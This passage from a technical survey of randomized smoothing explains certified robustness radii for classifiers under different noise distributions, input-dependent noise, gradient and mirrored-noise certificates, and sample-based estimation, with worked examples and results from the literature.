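p(x) = E[h(Σ^(1/2)(Σ^(−1/2)x + Z))] = p̃(Σ^(−1/2)x).

Moving x by δ moves the argument of p̃ by Σ^(−1/2)δ. By the lemma for σ = 1, the probit score therefore changes by at most ‖Σ^(−1/2)δ‖, and the prediction is safe whenever

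‖Σ^(−1/2)δ‖ < ½(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

These perturbations fill an ellipsoid that is longest in the direction where the noise is largest. Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021) prove this result in *ANCER* by bounding the gradient. The result is as tight as the original because half-spaces remain half-spaces when the input is rescaled.

In the running example, the right-hand side is 1.418. With two coordinates and noise levels of 0.5 and 1, the ellipsoid reaches 0.709 along the first coordinate and 1.418 along the second. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (Hong and Hong, 2022) certifies only a ball, whose radius depends on the smallest σ_i and is 0.709 here. That is the largest ball inside the ellipsoid, so the theorem is correct but leaves out some moves that the ellipsoid covers, such as 1.2 along the second coordinate.

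No single Σ suits every image, so Eiras and colleagues search for one per image, maximising the volume of the ellipsoid while requiring it to contain the largest ball that a single noise level could certify. On CIFAR-10, with networks trained by Cohen and colleagues' method, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 51% with a fixed σ, 62% with one σ chosen per image and 77% with a full set of σ_i per image. On ImageNet, the figures were 56%, 59% and 70%. However, choosing the noise per image makes it depend on the input, which creates a difficulty discussed below.

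### From the density of the noise to a radius

For noise that isn't Gaussian, Yang and colleagues' differential method needs the steepest slope at each value of p. Let V be the noise vector and γ its density. Differentiating the density, as in Stein's formula, gives

slope of p along u = E[h(x + V)·s(V)], with s(v) = −u·∇ln γ(v).

For Gaussian noise, s(V) is (Z·u)/σ. The exchange argument works for any s. Among base classifiers with average p, the steepest one returns the class on the noise draws where s is largest. S(p) is the largest such slope over all unit vectors u. The one-class radius is the integral of 1/S(q) from 1/2 to p_A.

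"Length 1" depends on how we measure distance. Take ℓ1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates. The slope is linear in u, so the worst direction always changes a single coordinate. Now suppose that the noise coordinates are independent, each with density e^(−ψ) for a symmetric convex function ψ. Then s is ψ′ of the noise in that one coordinate. It grows with the noise, so the steepest base classifier is again a half-space. If a single noise coordinate has CDF F and density f, then S(p) = f(F⁻¹(p)), and the integral comes to

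F⁻¹(p_A).

For Gaussian noise, F⁻¹(p) = σΦ⁻¹(p), which is the familiar radius. Yang and colleagues prove that F⁻¹(p_A) is tight for this whole family, so the inverse Gaussian CDF appears in the lemma only because the noise is Gaussian.

### Uniform noise, where the linear bound is right

Draw each noise coordinate uniformly between −λ and λ, so that the noisy copies fill a cube. The density jumps at the faces, and we can't use its gradient, but a direct argument is shorter anyway. Move x by a small distance ε along one coordinate. The new cube loses a slab on one side and gains one on the other, each with a share ε/(2λ) of the volume. At worst the base classifier returns the class everywhere in the slab that leaves and nowhere in the slab that enters, so p falls by ε/(2λ). Changing the coordinates one after another gives

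|p(x + δ) − p(x)| ≤ ‖δ‖₁/(2λ).

The smoothed probability p is itself Lipschitz, with the same maximum slope at 0.6 as at 0.99, so it doesn't need to be transformed first. The two-class radius is λ(p_A − p_B), and the one-class radius is λ(2p_A − 1), which equals F⁻¹(p_A) for the uniform distribution. Eiras and colleagues prove a version with a different λ for each coordinate.

The table compares one-class ℓ1 radii for three kinds of noise, all with standard deviation 0.5. For uniform noise this means λ = 0.866.

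| Noise | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 | Limit p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.173 | 0.693 | 0.849 | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Gaussian | 0.127 | 0.641 | 1.163 | 1.545 | infinite |
| Laplace | 0.079 | 0.569 | 1.383 | 2.197 | infinite |

With uniform noise, a finite radius at p = 1 is correct. If a base classifier returns A throughout the cube around x and B everywhere outside it, then p_A = 1, but moving slightly more than λ along one coordinate puts more than half of the new cube in the region where it returns B.

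Yang and colleagues found that uniform noise works better than Laplace noise against ℓ1 attacks, contrary to what one might conclude from the last columns. At ℓ1 radius 1 on CIFAR-10, uniform noise gave a certified accuracy of 59% and Laplace noise 39%. At radius 3.5 the figures were 22% and 4%, and uniform noise also did better at every radius they list for ImageNet. They picked the best noise level for each radius, so the cap at λ mattered less than it does in a table with one fixed level. A network's p_A also depends on the noise added to its inputs, and the formulas don't capture that dependence.

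Noise without a cube's sharp faces can also give a linear radius. Yang and colleagues' main example has density proportional to e^(−‖v‖∞/λ), where ‖v‖∞ is the largest absolute coordinate. Moving along coordinate i changes this density only where coordinate i is the largest in absolute value, which happens with probability 1/(2d) for each sign. The steepest slope is therefore 1/(2dλ), except at extreme values of p, and the radius is at least 2dλ(p_A − ½). The factor d reflects wider noise rather than an advantage in high dimensions, because the largest absolute coordinate averages dλ, making the noise about as wide as a cube with that half-width.

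No choice of noise makes certificates based only on label probabilities useful for every distance measure. Yang and colleagues prove that when an attacker can change each of the d coordinates by up to r, such certificates become useless once r exceeds the order of 1/√d.

### When the noise level depends on the input

A small σ keeps the smoothed classifier accurate near class boundaries, while a large σ allows larger radii far from them. It is tempting to let σ vary with x. Write P(x, σ) for the smoothed probability at input x and noise level σ, and let σ′ be the rate at which σ(x) changes as x moves along u. By the chain rule,

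slope of G along u = (∂P/∂u + σ′·∂P/∂σ) / φ(G).

The lemma bounds the part with ∂P/∂u by 1/σ and says nothing about the part with ∂P/∂σ. To see how large that part can be, differentiate the noise density with respect to σ:

∂P/∂σ = E[h(x + σZ)(‖Z‖² − d)] / σ.

In Stein's formula, the base classifier's output is multiplied by Z·u, which has standard deviation 1. Here it is multiplied by ‖Z‖² − d, which has standard deviation √(2d), or 78 for a CIFAR-10 image. The dimension, absent from the original bound, has come back. For large d the sum (Z·u) + σ′(‖Z‖² − d) is close to Gaussian, so the exchange argument gives a worst-case slope for G of approximately

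√(1 + 2dσ′²) / σ.

If σ changes by 0.1 per unit of distance, the bound is about eight times the usual 1/σ. Keeping the bound within 10% of 1/σ on CIFAR-10 requires σ to change by no more than about 0.006 per unit.

A base classifier that reaches such slopes reacts to the length of the noise. At σ = 0.5, the noise vector for a CIFAR-10 image has a mean length of 27.7 and a standard deviation of 0.35. If the base classifier returns B within a distance of 27.26 from x and A beyond it, then p_A = 0.9 and the usual one-class radius is 0.641. Reducing σ to 0.49 without moving the input lowers p_A to 0.39. So if σ(x) falls by 2% right next to x, an attacker can change the label with hardly any perturbation.

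Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, reach the same conclusion through the Neyman–Pearson lemma. When the two Gaussians have different widths, the worst-case region is a ball or the outside of a ball instead of a half-space. They calculate how far σ can fall between x and x + δ before no certificate is possible, however short δ is. For p_A = 0.999, σ at x + δ must be at least 95.3% of σ at x on CIFAR-10, and at least 99.4% on ImageNet. With a constant σ = 0.5, the same p_A certifies a radius of 1.55. These limits are slightly too loose: for p_A = 0.9 on CIFAR-10 their formula gives 97.3%, but the ball-shaped classifier above already rules out a certificate at 98.4%. They construct a valid certificate for a slowly varying σ, but say the design needs further improvement.

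Hong and Hong use a small neural network to set the mean and size of the noise for every pixel of an image. Their theorem assumes a fixed mean and covariance, but the network computes new ones when an attacker changes the image, so the theorem alone doesn't certify the combined system. Eiras and colleagues recognise this problem in their own method. To solve it, their system stores each region it certifies together with its noise, and abstains if a new region overlaps an old one. As a result, an answer can depend on which inputs came earlier, and the time per input grows with the number of stored regions.

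### Dual randomized smoothing

The usual radius holds as far out from x as σ stays constant, and Sun and colleagues use this to build a classifier that needs no memory. A first smoothed classifier, the variance estimator, assigns each image one of a few noise levels, such as 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Because it is itself smoothed with a fixed noise level, its choice can't change within a radius R_σ. A second classifier, smoothed with the chosen level, labels the image and has the usual radius R_c. The certified radius of the combined classifier is the smaller of R_σ and R_c. Both radii are estimated from samples, so their error probabilities add up, and Sun and colleagues allow each stage half of the total.

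To train the estimator, they compute the certified radius of each training image at every candidate noise level. They turn these radii into soft targets, so an image with radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 counts almost equally towards all three levels, while one with radii of 0, 1.6 and 0 counts mostly towards the middle level. They then fine-tune the label classifier on the noise levels that the estimator selects.

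The table gives their certified accuracy on ImageNet in percent. The base classifier first removes noise with a diffusion model. Multiscale, an earlier method by Jeong and Shin, tries several fixed noise levels and keeps the largest that certifies the image.

| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
| Fixed σ = 1 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
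| Multiscale, fine-tuned | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual smoothing | 67.8 | 54.6 | 40.4 | 28.0 | 15.6 |
| Dual smoothing, fine-tuned | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

Sun and colleagues stress dual smoothing's gains over Multiscale, which reach 17% at radius 1. That figure is relative and amounts to seven percentage points. At radius 2, Multiscale is well ahead. The plain classifier with fixed noise of σ = 0.5 beats dual smoothing at every reported radius up to 1.5, even without fine-tuning, but certifies nothing at radius 2.

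The case for varying σ is stronger on CIFAR-10, where the fine-tuned system certified 45.3% of images at radius 0.5 and 6.7% at radius 2. Fixed noise of 0.25 gave 57.0% and 0%, and fixed noise of 1 gave 32.2% and 4.9%, so neither does well at both radii. The fine-tuned system took 22.6 seconds to certify an image, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing.

Given the design, the loss relative to the best fixed level could arise because the estimator chooses a poor level or because R_σ is smaller than R_c. Neither makes the certificate invalid. Sun and colleagues have had their proofs checked in Lean, a program that verifies each logical step.

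### Confidence and calibration

A majority vote ignores the base classifier's confidence. Suppose that 95% of noisy copies get label A, each with a confidence of only 0.51. At σ = 0.5 the vote certifies a radius of 0.82, the same as if every confidence were 0.99. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* averages the scores instead and certifies the average. The lemma gives lower and upper bounds on this average after a perturbation. For example, if the average is 0.9 at x and σ = 0.5, a perturbation of size 0.3 keeps it between Φ(1.28 − 0.6) = 0.752 and Φ(1.28 + 0.6) = 0.970.

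We can do better by using the whole distribution of scores. For each threshold s, the event that the score is at least s is a hard output with its own smoothed probability P_s, so the lemma applies to it. The average score is the integral of P_s over s from 0 to 1, and after the perturbation it is at least

∫ Φ(Φ⁻¹(P_s) − ‖δ‖/σ) ds.

If the score is 0.95 on 90% of the noisy copies and 0.45 on the rest, the average is again 0.9, but using the distribution raises the lower limit after a move of 0.3 from 0.752 to 0.826. If every copy scores 0.55, the average alone guarantees a score above one half only up to a distance of 0.063, while the distribution guarantees it at any distance. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distribution-based method gave clearly higher certified accuracy at radius 0.25.

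A model's confidence is useful only if it matches how often the model is right, a property called calibration. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) shows that an attacker can ruin calibration without changing any predicted label. For an ordinary ImageNet network, small perturbations raised the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 3.7% to 47.2%.

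Their certificate starts from images whose predicted labels are already certified not to change within the radius. The Brier score, a measure of calibration, averages the squared difference between the confidence and a target, which is 1 for correct predictions and 0 for wrong ones. It is largest when every correct prediction has its lowest possible confidence and every wrong one its highest, so the two-sided bound gives the worst case directly. For a correct prediction at 0.9, the squared difference is 0.01, and it rises to about 0.06 at the lower limit of 0.752.

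The calibration error is harder to bound because it is computed by grouping predictions into bins of similar confidence, and an attacker can push predictions from one bin into another. Emde and colleagues search numerically for the arrangement that gives the largest error. The search can miss the maximum and return too low a value, so the result is an estimate, not a guarantee. They also trained networks against such attacks. Among CIFAR-10 models with nearly the best certified accuracy at radius 1, this lowered the estimated worst-case calibration error from 56% to 47%, which is still very poor.

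### Boxes, images and forecasts

Many models return outputs that one can't sensibly average, such as a box around a face. The method in *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) needs only a distance between outputs. It runs the model on noisy copies of the input and returns the centre of the smallest ball in output space that contains at least half of the results.

The lemma applies to the smoothed probability that the output for a noisy copy lies within R of this centre. If this probability exceeds Φ(r/σ) at x, it exceeds one half after any perturbation of length up to r. For r = 2σ, R must be large enough to include 97.7% of the outputs. At the perturbed input, the new smallest ball also holds at least half of the outputs and has a radius of at most R. The two balls overlap because their shares of the outputs add up to more than 100%, so their centres are at most 2R apart. Finding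 the smallest ball exactly can be very slow, so Kumar and Goldstein use an approximate centre, which raises the limit to 3R.

They tested this on a face detector with perturbations of up to 0.5 and r = 2σ. For the median of fifty test images, the box after an attack was guaranteed to overlap the original by at least 80%, apart from a small probability of error due to sampling.

A probabilistic forecaster returns a distribution for each future value, such as next week's demand for a product. If we average these distributions over noisy versions of the past data, the predicted chance that demand exceeds any threshold c is a smoothed number between 0 and 1. If the averaged forecast gives a 10% chance of selling more than 100 units, a change of 0.3 in the past data at σ = 0.5 can raise that chance to at most 25%.

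Applying the lemma at every threshold limits how far the whole forecast can shift. For example, the median after the attack must lie between the 27% and 73% quantiles of the original forecast. Yoon and colleagues define robustness by the Wasserstein distance, which for a single future value is the average distance between matching quantiles of two forecasts. If the smoothed forecast is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 units, no quantile can move by more than 10‖δ‖/σ. With σ = 0.5, a change of 0.3 in the data therefore shifts the forecast by a Wasserstein distance of at most 6 units.

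## What does the bound ignore about a smoothed classifier?

Every smoothed probability has a 1/σ-Lipschitz probit score, but many functions with this property cannot come from smoothing. The one-class radius also uses only one measurement of the base classifier, the smoothed probability p at x. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes this as the black-box property that lets randomized smoothing work with any classifier. It also means that very different base classifiers with the same p get the same radius. Measuring more about the noisy copies can enlarge the radius, though the most obvious extra measurement, the gradient of p, helps less than one might hope.

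### A Lipschitz score that smoothing cannot produce

In one dimension, let

p(x) = Φ(1.28 − |x|/σ).

The probit score of this function p is a tent with its peak at zero and a slope of magnitude 1/σ on each side, so p satisfies the lemma. But the tent has a kink at its peak, and so does p. Every smoothed probability has derivatives of every order, so smoothing a base classifier can't produce p.

Rounding off the peak slightly doesn't help, because smoothing also limits how sharply p can bend. Differentiating Stein's formula once more gives

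second derivative of p along u = E[h(x + σZ)((Z·u)² − 1)] / σ².

By the exchange argument, the second derivative along u is lowest when h is 1 on the draws with |Z·u| ≤ c and 0 elsewhere, where c = Φ⁻¹((1 + p)/2). Its lowest value is −2cφ(c)/σ², which is −1.36 for p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5. A smoothed classifier therefore cannot have the tent's kink, where the slope drops abruptly, because its second derivative is finite.

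The same slab also minimises the average of p at two points on opposite sides of x. At σ = 0.5, the tent falls from 0.9 at zero to 0.5 at both −0.641 and 0.641. Any smoothed probability that is 0.9 at zero must average at least 0.64 over those two points, so smoothed functions cannot closely approximate the tent. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar limit to conclude that randomized smoothing cannot approximate every Lipschitz function, and the tent illustrates this.

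A smooth function can also satisfy the bound without being the score of any smoothed classifier. For example, sin(x)/σ has derivatives of every order and a slope of at most 1/σ. Its slope is exactly 1/σ at zero, and a smoothed probability whose score is that steep at even one input must come from a half-space. Its score would then be a straight line, which sin(x)/σ is not.

The limit on bending makes the gradient at x informative, because G can go from flat to its steepest slope only over some distance. If we knew only that G was 1/σ-Lipschitz, learning that its gradient at x is zero would not enlarge the radius, because G could be flat on a tiny patch around x and fall at the full rate from the edge of the patch.

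### How wrong the radius can be

The probability p can fall to one half at exactly the one-class radius only if the base classifier's top-class region is a half-space, apart from differences of zero volume. With any other base classifier, the top class keeps its majority beyond that radius. Two examples with p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, where the certified radius is 0.641, show how much farther.

Suppose first that the base classifier returns A everywhere except in a flat band between 0.42 and 0.64 away from x. Even a Gaussian centred on the band puts only 17% of its probability inside it, so the smoothed classifier returns A at every input. The true distance from x to a different prediction is therefore infinite.

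In the second example, the base classifier returns A within a distance of 28.16 from a CIFAR-10 image and B everywhere else. This is the earlier ball-shaped classifier with its labels swapped and a slightly larger ball, and again 90% of noisy copies get label A. Moving the input by r increases the copies' typical distance from the original image by only about r²/55, because the move is almost perpendicular to nearly every noise vector. The attacker must therefore move the input by 5.0, about eight times the certified radius, to bring p down to one half.

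In *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues study this loss for noise drawn uniformly from a ball. They define the perfect certificate as the lowest value p takes within the attacker's reach, and compare it with the lower bound computed from p(x) alone. When the other class fills a cone with its tip at x, the difference grows as the cone narrows. In the limit of an infinitely thin cone, the difference approaches 1 as the dimension rises, so the bound falls toward zero even though A wins everywhere.

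To see whether real networks have such boundaries, they compared p at two noise sizes. Where the bound is exact, p falls as the noise gets wider, as it does for a half-space under Gaussian noise. For CIFAR-10 networks trained with uniform noise of radius 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, they increased the radius by 0.05, and p rose at nearly half of the correctly classified images. The bound can't be exact at those images, but the test doesn't measure how loose it is there.

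### Adding the gradient

Two groups independently worked out the best certificate that uses both p(x) and its gradient. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues call it a first-order certificate in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, while Levine and colleagues call it second-order.

Both solve the following problem. Among all base outputs h with values between 0 and 1 that satisfy

E[h(x + σZ)] = p(x) and E[h(x + σZ)Z]/σ = ∇p(x),

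find the one with the lowest average around x + δ. If that average exceeds one half, δ is safe. Mohapatra and colleagues set this up for any list of known local facts about p, so Cohen and colleagues' certificate is the case with only the first constraint.

Let r = ‖δ‖/σ, and let s be the component of the noise Z along δ, in units of σ. The likelihood ratio in Cohen and colleagues' proof is then e^(rs − r²/2), and their worst-case classifier returns the class wherever this ratio is below a constant. A generalised Neyman–Pearson lemma, published by Chernoff and Scheffé in 1952, shows that the gradient constraint replaces the constant with a linear function of Z. The attacker does best to move directly against the gradient, in which case the linear function depends only on s. An exponential curve lies below a straight line on at most one interval, so the worst base classifier returns the class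 in a slab −b ≤ s ≤ a and another label on both sides.

Three equations determine the slab and the radius σr:

Φ(a) + Φ(b) − 1 = p,

φ(a) − φ(b) = σ‖∇p(x)‖,

Φ(a − r) + Φ(b + r) − 1 = ½.

The first two equations match the measurements, and the third gives the point where the slab loses its majority. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* prints the second equation with a and b swapped in its corollary on the ℓ2 radius. That would put the nearer boundary on the wrong side, and for a half-space it would certify an unlimited distance. The constraint that the corollary starts from has the correct sign, as does Levine and colleagues' theorem.

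If the gradient is as large as the lemma allows, σ‖∇p‖ = φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), the far boundary b moves to infinity. The slab becomes a half-space with a = Φ⁻¹(p), and the radius is the usual σΦ⁻¹(p). Only a half-space can have a gradient this large, so the two measurements determine the classifier completely. The ℓ2 radius does not increase, but Mohapatra and colleagues prove that the certified region grows to include everything on the correct side of the boundary.

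The radius increases most when the gradient is zero. Then a = b = Φ⁻¹((1 + p)/2), which is 1.645 for p = 0.9. The third equation gives r = 1.644, so at σ = 0.5 the radius rises from 0.641 to 0.822. The table shows the gain for other probabilities, with radii in units of σ.

| p | Radius from p alone | Radius if the gradient is zero | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 169% |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 1.27 | 51% |
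| 0.9 | 1.28 | 1.64 | 28% |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 2.58 | 11% |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | 3.29 | 6% |

Levine and colleagues point out that the gradient can be zero when the errors lie in only two opposite regions, an arrangement they call a sandwich, instead of surrounding x evenly as in the ball example. The attacker moves towards one region, which holds half of the errors, so the radius is almost the one that p alone would give if errors were half as frequent. The certificate is tight, so no proof can guarantee a larger radius from p and the gradient alone. Levine and colleagues present this as a negative result.

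### Why the gradient is expensive to measure

Averaging the base classifier's gradients over noisy copies of the input fails to estimate the smoothed classifier's gradient for hard classifiers, such as the step function, and can fail for soft ones too. If the slope is 2N on one in every 2N copies and zero on the rest, the average slope is 1, but N random copies will all miss the steep part about 60% of the time.

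Stein's formula avoids this by averaging h(x + σZ)·Z, but the average has d coordinates, each with its own sampling error. For a CIFAR-10 image with p = 0.9 and 100,000 samples, these errors form a vector of length about 0.17, while the vector being estimated, σ∇p, has length at most 0.175. Mohapatra and colleagues put the number of samples needed for a useful estimate of the whole vector at 10 billion for CIFAR-10 and nearly a trillion for ImageNet.

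The ℓ2 certificate needs only an upper bound on the gradient's length. Levine and colleagues estimate the squared length from pairs of independent noise vectors. They take the dot product of each pair and count it only if both noisy copies of the image get the label. Each dot product varies by about √d, so the number of samples must grow in proportion to d. For an image with only 49 pixels, their error bound leaves an uncertainty of about 0.035 in the squared length of σ∇p after 10 million samples, which is more than the largest possible squared length for p = 0.9 (0.031).

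Mohapatra and colleagues split the sample in half, average each half, and take the dot product of the two averages. This effectively uses every pairing between the halves, and the required sample size grows only as √d. They also subtract 1/2 from h to reduce the variance. With 200,000 samples on CIFAR-10, the corresponding uncertainty in their estimate is about 0.001, before a further correction for error along the gradient itself.

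### What the experiments gained

Levine and colleagues tested their certificate on MNIST images of handwritten digits, shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels. At σ = 0.25, they saw no significant increase in the radii until they used 10 million samples per image. The gains were smaller with less noise (σ = 0.12), because p was closer to 1.

Mohapatra and colleagues reused Cohen and colleagues' networks at noise levels from 0.12 to 1, with 200,000 samples per image on CIFAR-10 and 1.25 million on ImageNet. Even with the better estimator, certified accuracy against ℓ2 attacks improved only slightly. It improved much more against ℓ1 attacks and against ℓ2 attacks confined to the red channel, because an attacker with fewer options may be unable to move against the gradient. The ℓ1 results were still worse than those with uniform noise.

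They explain the small ℓ2 gain by saying that existing radii are already near-optimal. This is true in the sense that, for the confident predictions in the table, even a perfectly known gradient adds little. But the radii can still be far from the true distances. In the ball example, the gradient is zero, and knowing this raises the radius from 0.641 to only 0.822, while the true distance is 5.0.

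Higher derivatives could close the gap in principle. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that the Taylor series of p at any input converges to p everywhere, so the derivatives at x together determine p at every other input. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* notes that it is hard to use information beyond the second order, and takes measurements under a second noise distribution instead. The ball example suggests why that can be powerful in high dimensions. Reducing σ from 0.5 to 0.49 raises the ball's p from 0.9 to 0.998, but would raise a half-space's p from 0.9 to only 0.904. Ettedgui and colleagues prove that using enough noise distributions can bring the bound arbitrarily close to the perfect certificate, but the number in their proof grows exponentially with the dimension.

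### Mirrored noise

Levine and colleagues also propose Gaussian dipole smoothing, a measurement that takes less computation. They classify each noisy copy x + σZ and its mirror image x − σZ. If both copies get a wrong label, the two errors lie on opposite sides of x, so an attacker can't move towards both.

Let C_S = E[h(x + σZ)h(x − σZ)], which for a hard classifier is the probability that both copies get the label, and let C_N = p − C_S. With c = Φ⁻¹((1 + C_S)/2) and r = ‖δ‖/σ as before, the bound is

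p(x + δ) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(C_N) − r) + Φ(c − r) − Φ(−c − r).

The proof splits h into a symmetric part, h(x + σz)h(x − σz), and a remainder. Applying the ordinary half-space bound to the remainder gives the first term. For the symmetric part, the proof pairs each draw with its mirror image, and their combined likelihood ratio is proportional to e^(rs) + e^(−rs), which grows with distance from the centre. The worst symmetric part is therefore a slab centred on x, which gives the other two terms.

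In the running example, if no errors come in mirrored pairs, then C_S = 0.8 and C_N = 0.1, and the bound reduces to the ordinary radius of 0.641. The radius rises to 0.72 if half of the errors come in mirrored pairs, and to 0.822 if all of them do. If the two copies err independently, only 1% of the pairs contain two errors, and the radius is 0.655.

The next table shows the three certificates for four base classifiers with p = 0.9 at σ = 0.5. The last column gives the distance at which the smoothed classifier's label actually changes.

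| Where the base classifier returns A | From p | With gradient | With mirrored noise | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-space | 0.641 | 0.641 | 0.641 | 0.641 |
| Everywhere except a thin band | 0.641 | 0.70 | 0.641 | infinite |
| Slab centred on x | 0.641 | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.822 |
| Ball centred on x, 3,072 dimensions | 0.641 | 0.822 | 0.822 | 5.0 |

Dipole smoothing estimates only two probabilities, so the number of samples it needs doesn't depend on d. But a mirrored pair counts as one independent sample, and bounding two probabilities instead of one loses some precision. At σ = 0.25, Levine and colleagues found modest gains on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, especially with a million samples per image, although they ran that setting on only 100 test images per dataset. The gains were mainly on images with small radii. When the standard radius was large, the loss of precision could make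 the dipole radius smaller than the standard one, typically by less than 1%.

### How far is the certified radius from the true one?

Some recent papers use wording that blurs the difference between the bound and the true distance. Delattre and colleagues (2025) and *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) both define the certified radius as the largest perturbation that leaves the prediction unchanged. That is the true distance, but their formulas give lower bounds on it.

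The size of a successful adversarial perturbation is an upper bound on the true distance. Delattre and colleagues compared certified accuracy with accuracy under projected gradient descent on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, smoothing with σ = 0.12. Accuracy under attack was higher, and they attribute part of the difference to the base network's local smoothness, which the standard radius ignores. But their attack didn't target the smoothed classifier directly, and they say the accuracy they measured under attack is probably somewhat too high. Their adjusted radii rely on estimated slopes, so they offer the radii as an explanation of the gap, not as certificates.

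*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports a gap of up to 30 percentage points at σ = 0.25 for a language model that detects attacks on computer networks. This is weak evidence about the true distance. The perturbations came from transfer attacks, which are designed against a different model. The paper also compares a limit on the change in each coordinate with an ℓ2 radius of the same numerical value. Its certificates use only 200 noisy copies per input, and the paper attributes the size of the gap to this small number.

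A gap of this kind has at least three sources: sampling error in p, the worst-case assumption about the base classifier, and the attack's failure to find the nearest change of label. Neither experiment separates them. The effect of the worst-case assumption is clearest in a toy problem, where Levine and colleagues used 100 million samples to draw the certified circles around points of two interlocking spirals in the plane. Circles from the two classes nearly touched in many places along the boundary, which leaves little room for improvement there. But a boundary in the plane can't curve away from x in thousands of directions at once, as it does in the ball example.

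## What happens when the probabilities must be estimated from samples?

The lemma and the radius use exact smoothed probabilities, but a certifier can only run the base classifier on a finite number of noisy copies of the input and count the labels. If 900 of 1,000 copies get label A, then p_A is probably near 0.9, but it could be 0.88, in which case a radius computed from 0.9 would be too large. The certifier therefore needs a lower bound that is very unlikely to exceed the true p_A.

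### From votes to a radius

The certification procedure of Cohen and colleagues first guesses the top class by taking the most common label among 100 noisy copies of the input. It then draws 100,000 fresh copies, counts how many get that label, and computes a lower bound on the label's probability. If the bound exceeds one half, the procedure returns the label and the one-class radius, computed with the bound in place of p_A. Otherwise it abstains. Since Φ⁻¹ is increasing, a bound below p_A gives a radius below σΦ⁻¹(p_A), so the radius can be too large only if the bound exceeds p_A.

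The lower bound on p_A comes from a Clopper–Pearson interval (1934). Suppose k of n noisy copies get the label. For each candidate probability p, we calculate the chance that k or more copies would get it if p were the true value. The bound is the p at which this chance equals α, the error rate we accept, usually 0.001. Whatever the true p_A is, the bound exceeds it with probability at most α.

The table applies this to the running example, with σ = 0.5 and exactly 90% of the copies labelled A. The last column gives the radius when all copies get the same label.

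| Noisy copies | Lower bound on p_A | Radius | Radius if all votes agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.867 | 0.557 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.890 | 0.614 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.897 | 0.632 | 3.81σ |
| Exact probabilities | 0.900 | 0.641 | infinite |

Using the same votes to choose the label and estimate its probability would favour labels that received extra votes by chance. If two classes each had probability one half, this would double the error rate. With separate samples, a wrongly guessed class has a probability of at most one half, so the lower bound on that probability exceeds one half at most a fraction α of the time, and the procedure nearly always abstains.

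The error rate applies to each certificate, so α = 0.001 allows an average of ten false certificates on a test set of 10,000 images. With 100,000 copies, lowering α to one in a million reduces the radius in the example only slightly, from 0.632 to 0.628.

The certificate describes the exact smoothed classifier, which nobody can run. A deployed system also has to estimate its label from votes, and Cohen and colleagues have it abstain when the vote is too close. With σ = 0.25 on ImageNet, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 noisy copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make abstention much more common without leaving the certified radius by moving the input to a point where class A has barely more than half the probability.

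The guarantee also assumes exact arithmetic. In *Sound randomized smoothing in floating-point arithmetics*, Voráček and Hein give an example in which rounding leads to a certified radius of 1.26 around a point with an adversarial example 0.8 away.

### The ceiling on the radius

If p is the true probability, all n votes agree with probability pⁿ. Setting this equal to α gives the lower bound α^(1/n), so no certified radius can exceed

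σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

A base classifier that returns A everywhere has an infinite true radius, but 10,000 samples can certify at most 3.20σ, 100,000 at most 3.81σ, and a million at most 4.35σ. Cohen and colleagues say that certifying 4σ takes roughly 100,000 samples, but the formula gives about 218,000.

This ceiling explains why plots of certified accuracy fall abruptly to zero at some radius. It also reveals an error in Cohen and colleagues' summary table, which lists 19% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 2 for σ = 0.5. With 100,000 samples, the ceiling at that noise level is 1.91. The 19% figure probably belongs to σ = 1.

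Because n votes can produce only n + 1 different counts, the Clopper–Pearson bound's true error rate is usually below α, which makes the bound slightly too cautious. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, corrects this with an extra random number W between 0 and 1. When all votes agree, the bound becomes (α/W)^(1/n), which is never lower than the original. The error rate is now exactly α, and no other valid interval excludes wrong values more often. With 100,000 unanimous votes, however, the median ceiling rises only from 3.81σ to 3.84σ. When W is at most α, the bound is 1 and the radius is infinite, which happens in one unanimous vote in a thousand.

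### Stopping early

Often we only want to know whether an image is robust at one particular radius, and a few hundred votes may be enough to tell. But we can't check an ordinary interval after every vote and stop once it gives an answer, because each check adds another chance of error. Voráček instead uses confidence sequences, which give an interval after every vote, with probability 1 − α that all the intervals are correct.

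One way to build such a sequence is to imagine, for each candidate p, a gambler who bets on each vote at odds that would be fair if p were the true value. In a fair game, the chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 1/α is at most α. With α = 0.001, we can therefore discard p as soon as its gambler has 1,000 times the starting money. Another construction recomputes a Clopper–Pearson interval only when the number of votes has doubled, and allows the k-th interval an error probability of α/(k(k + 1)), so that the total over all intervals is α.

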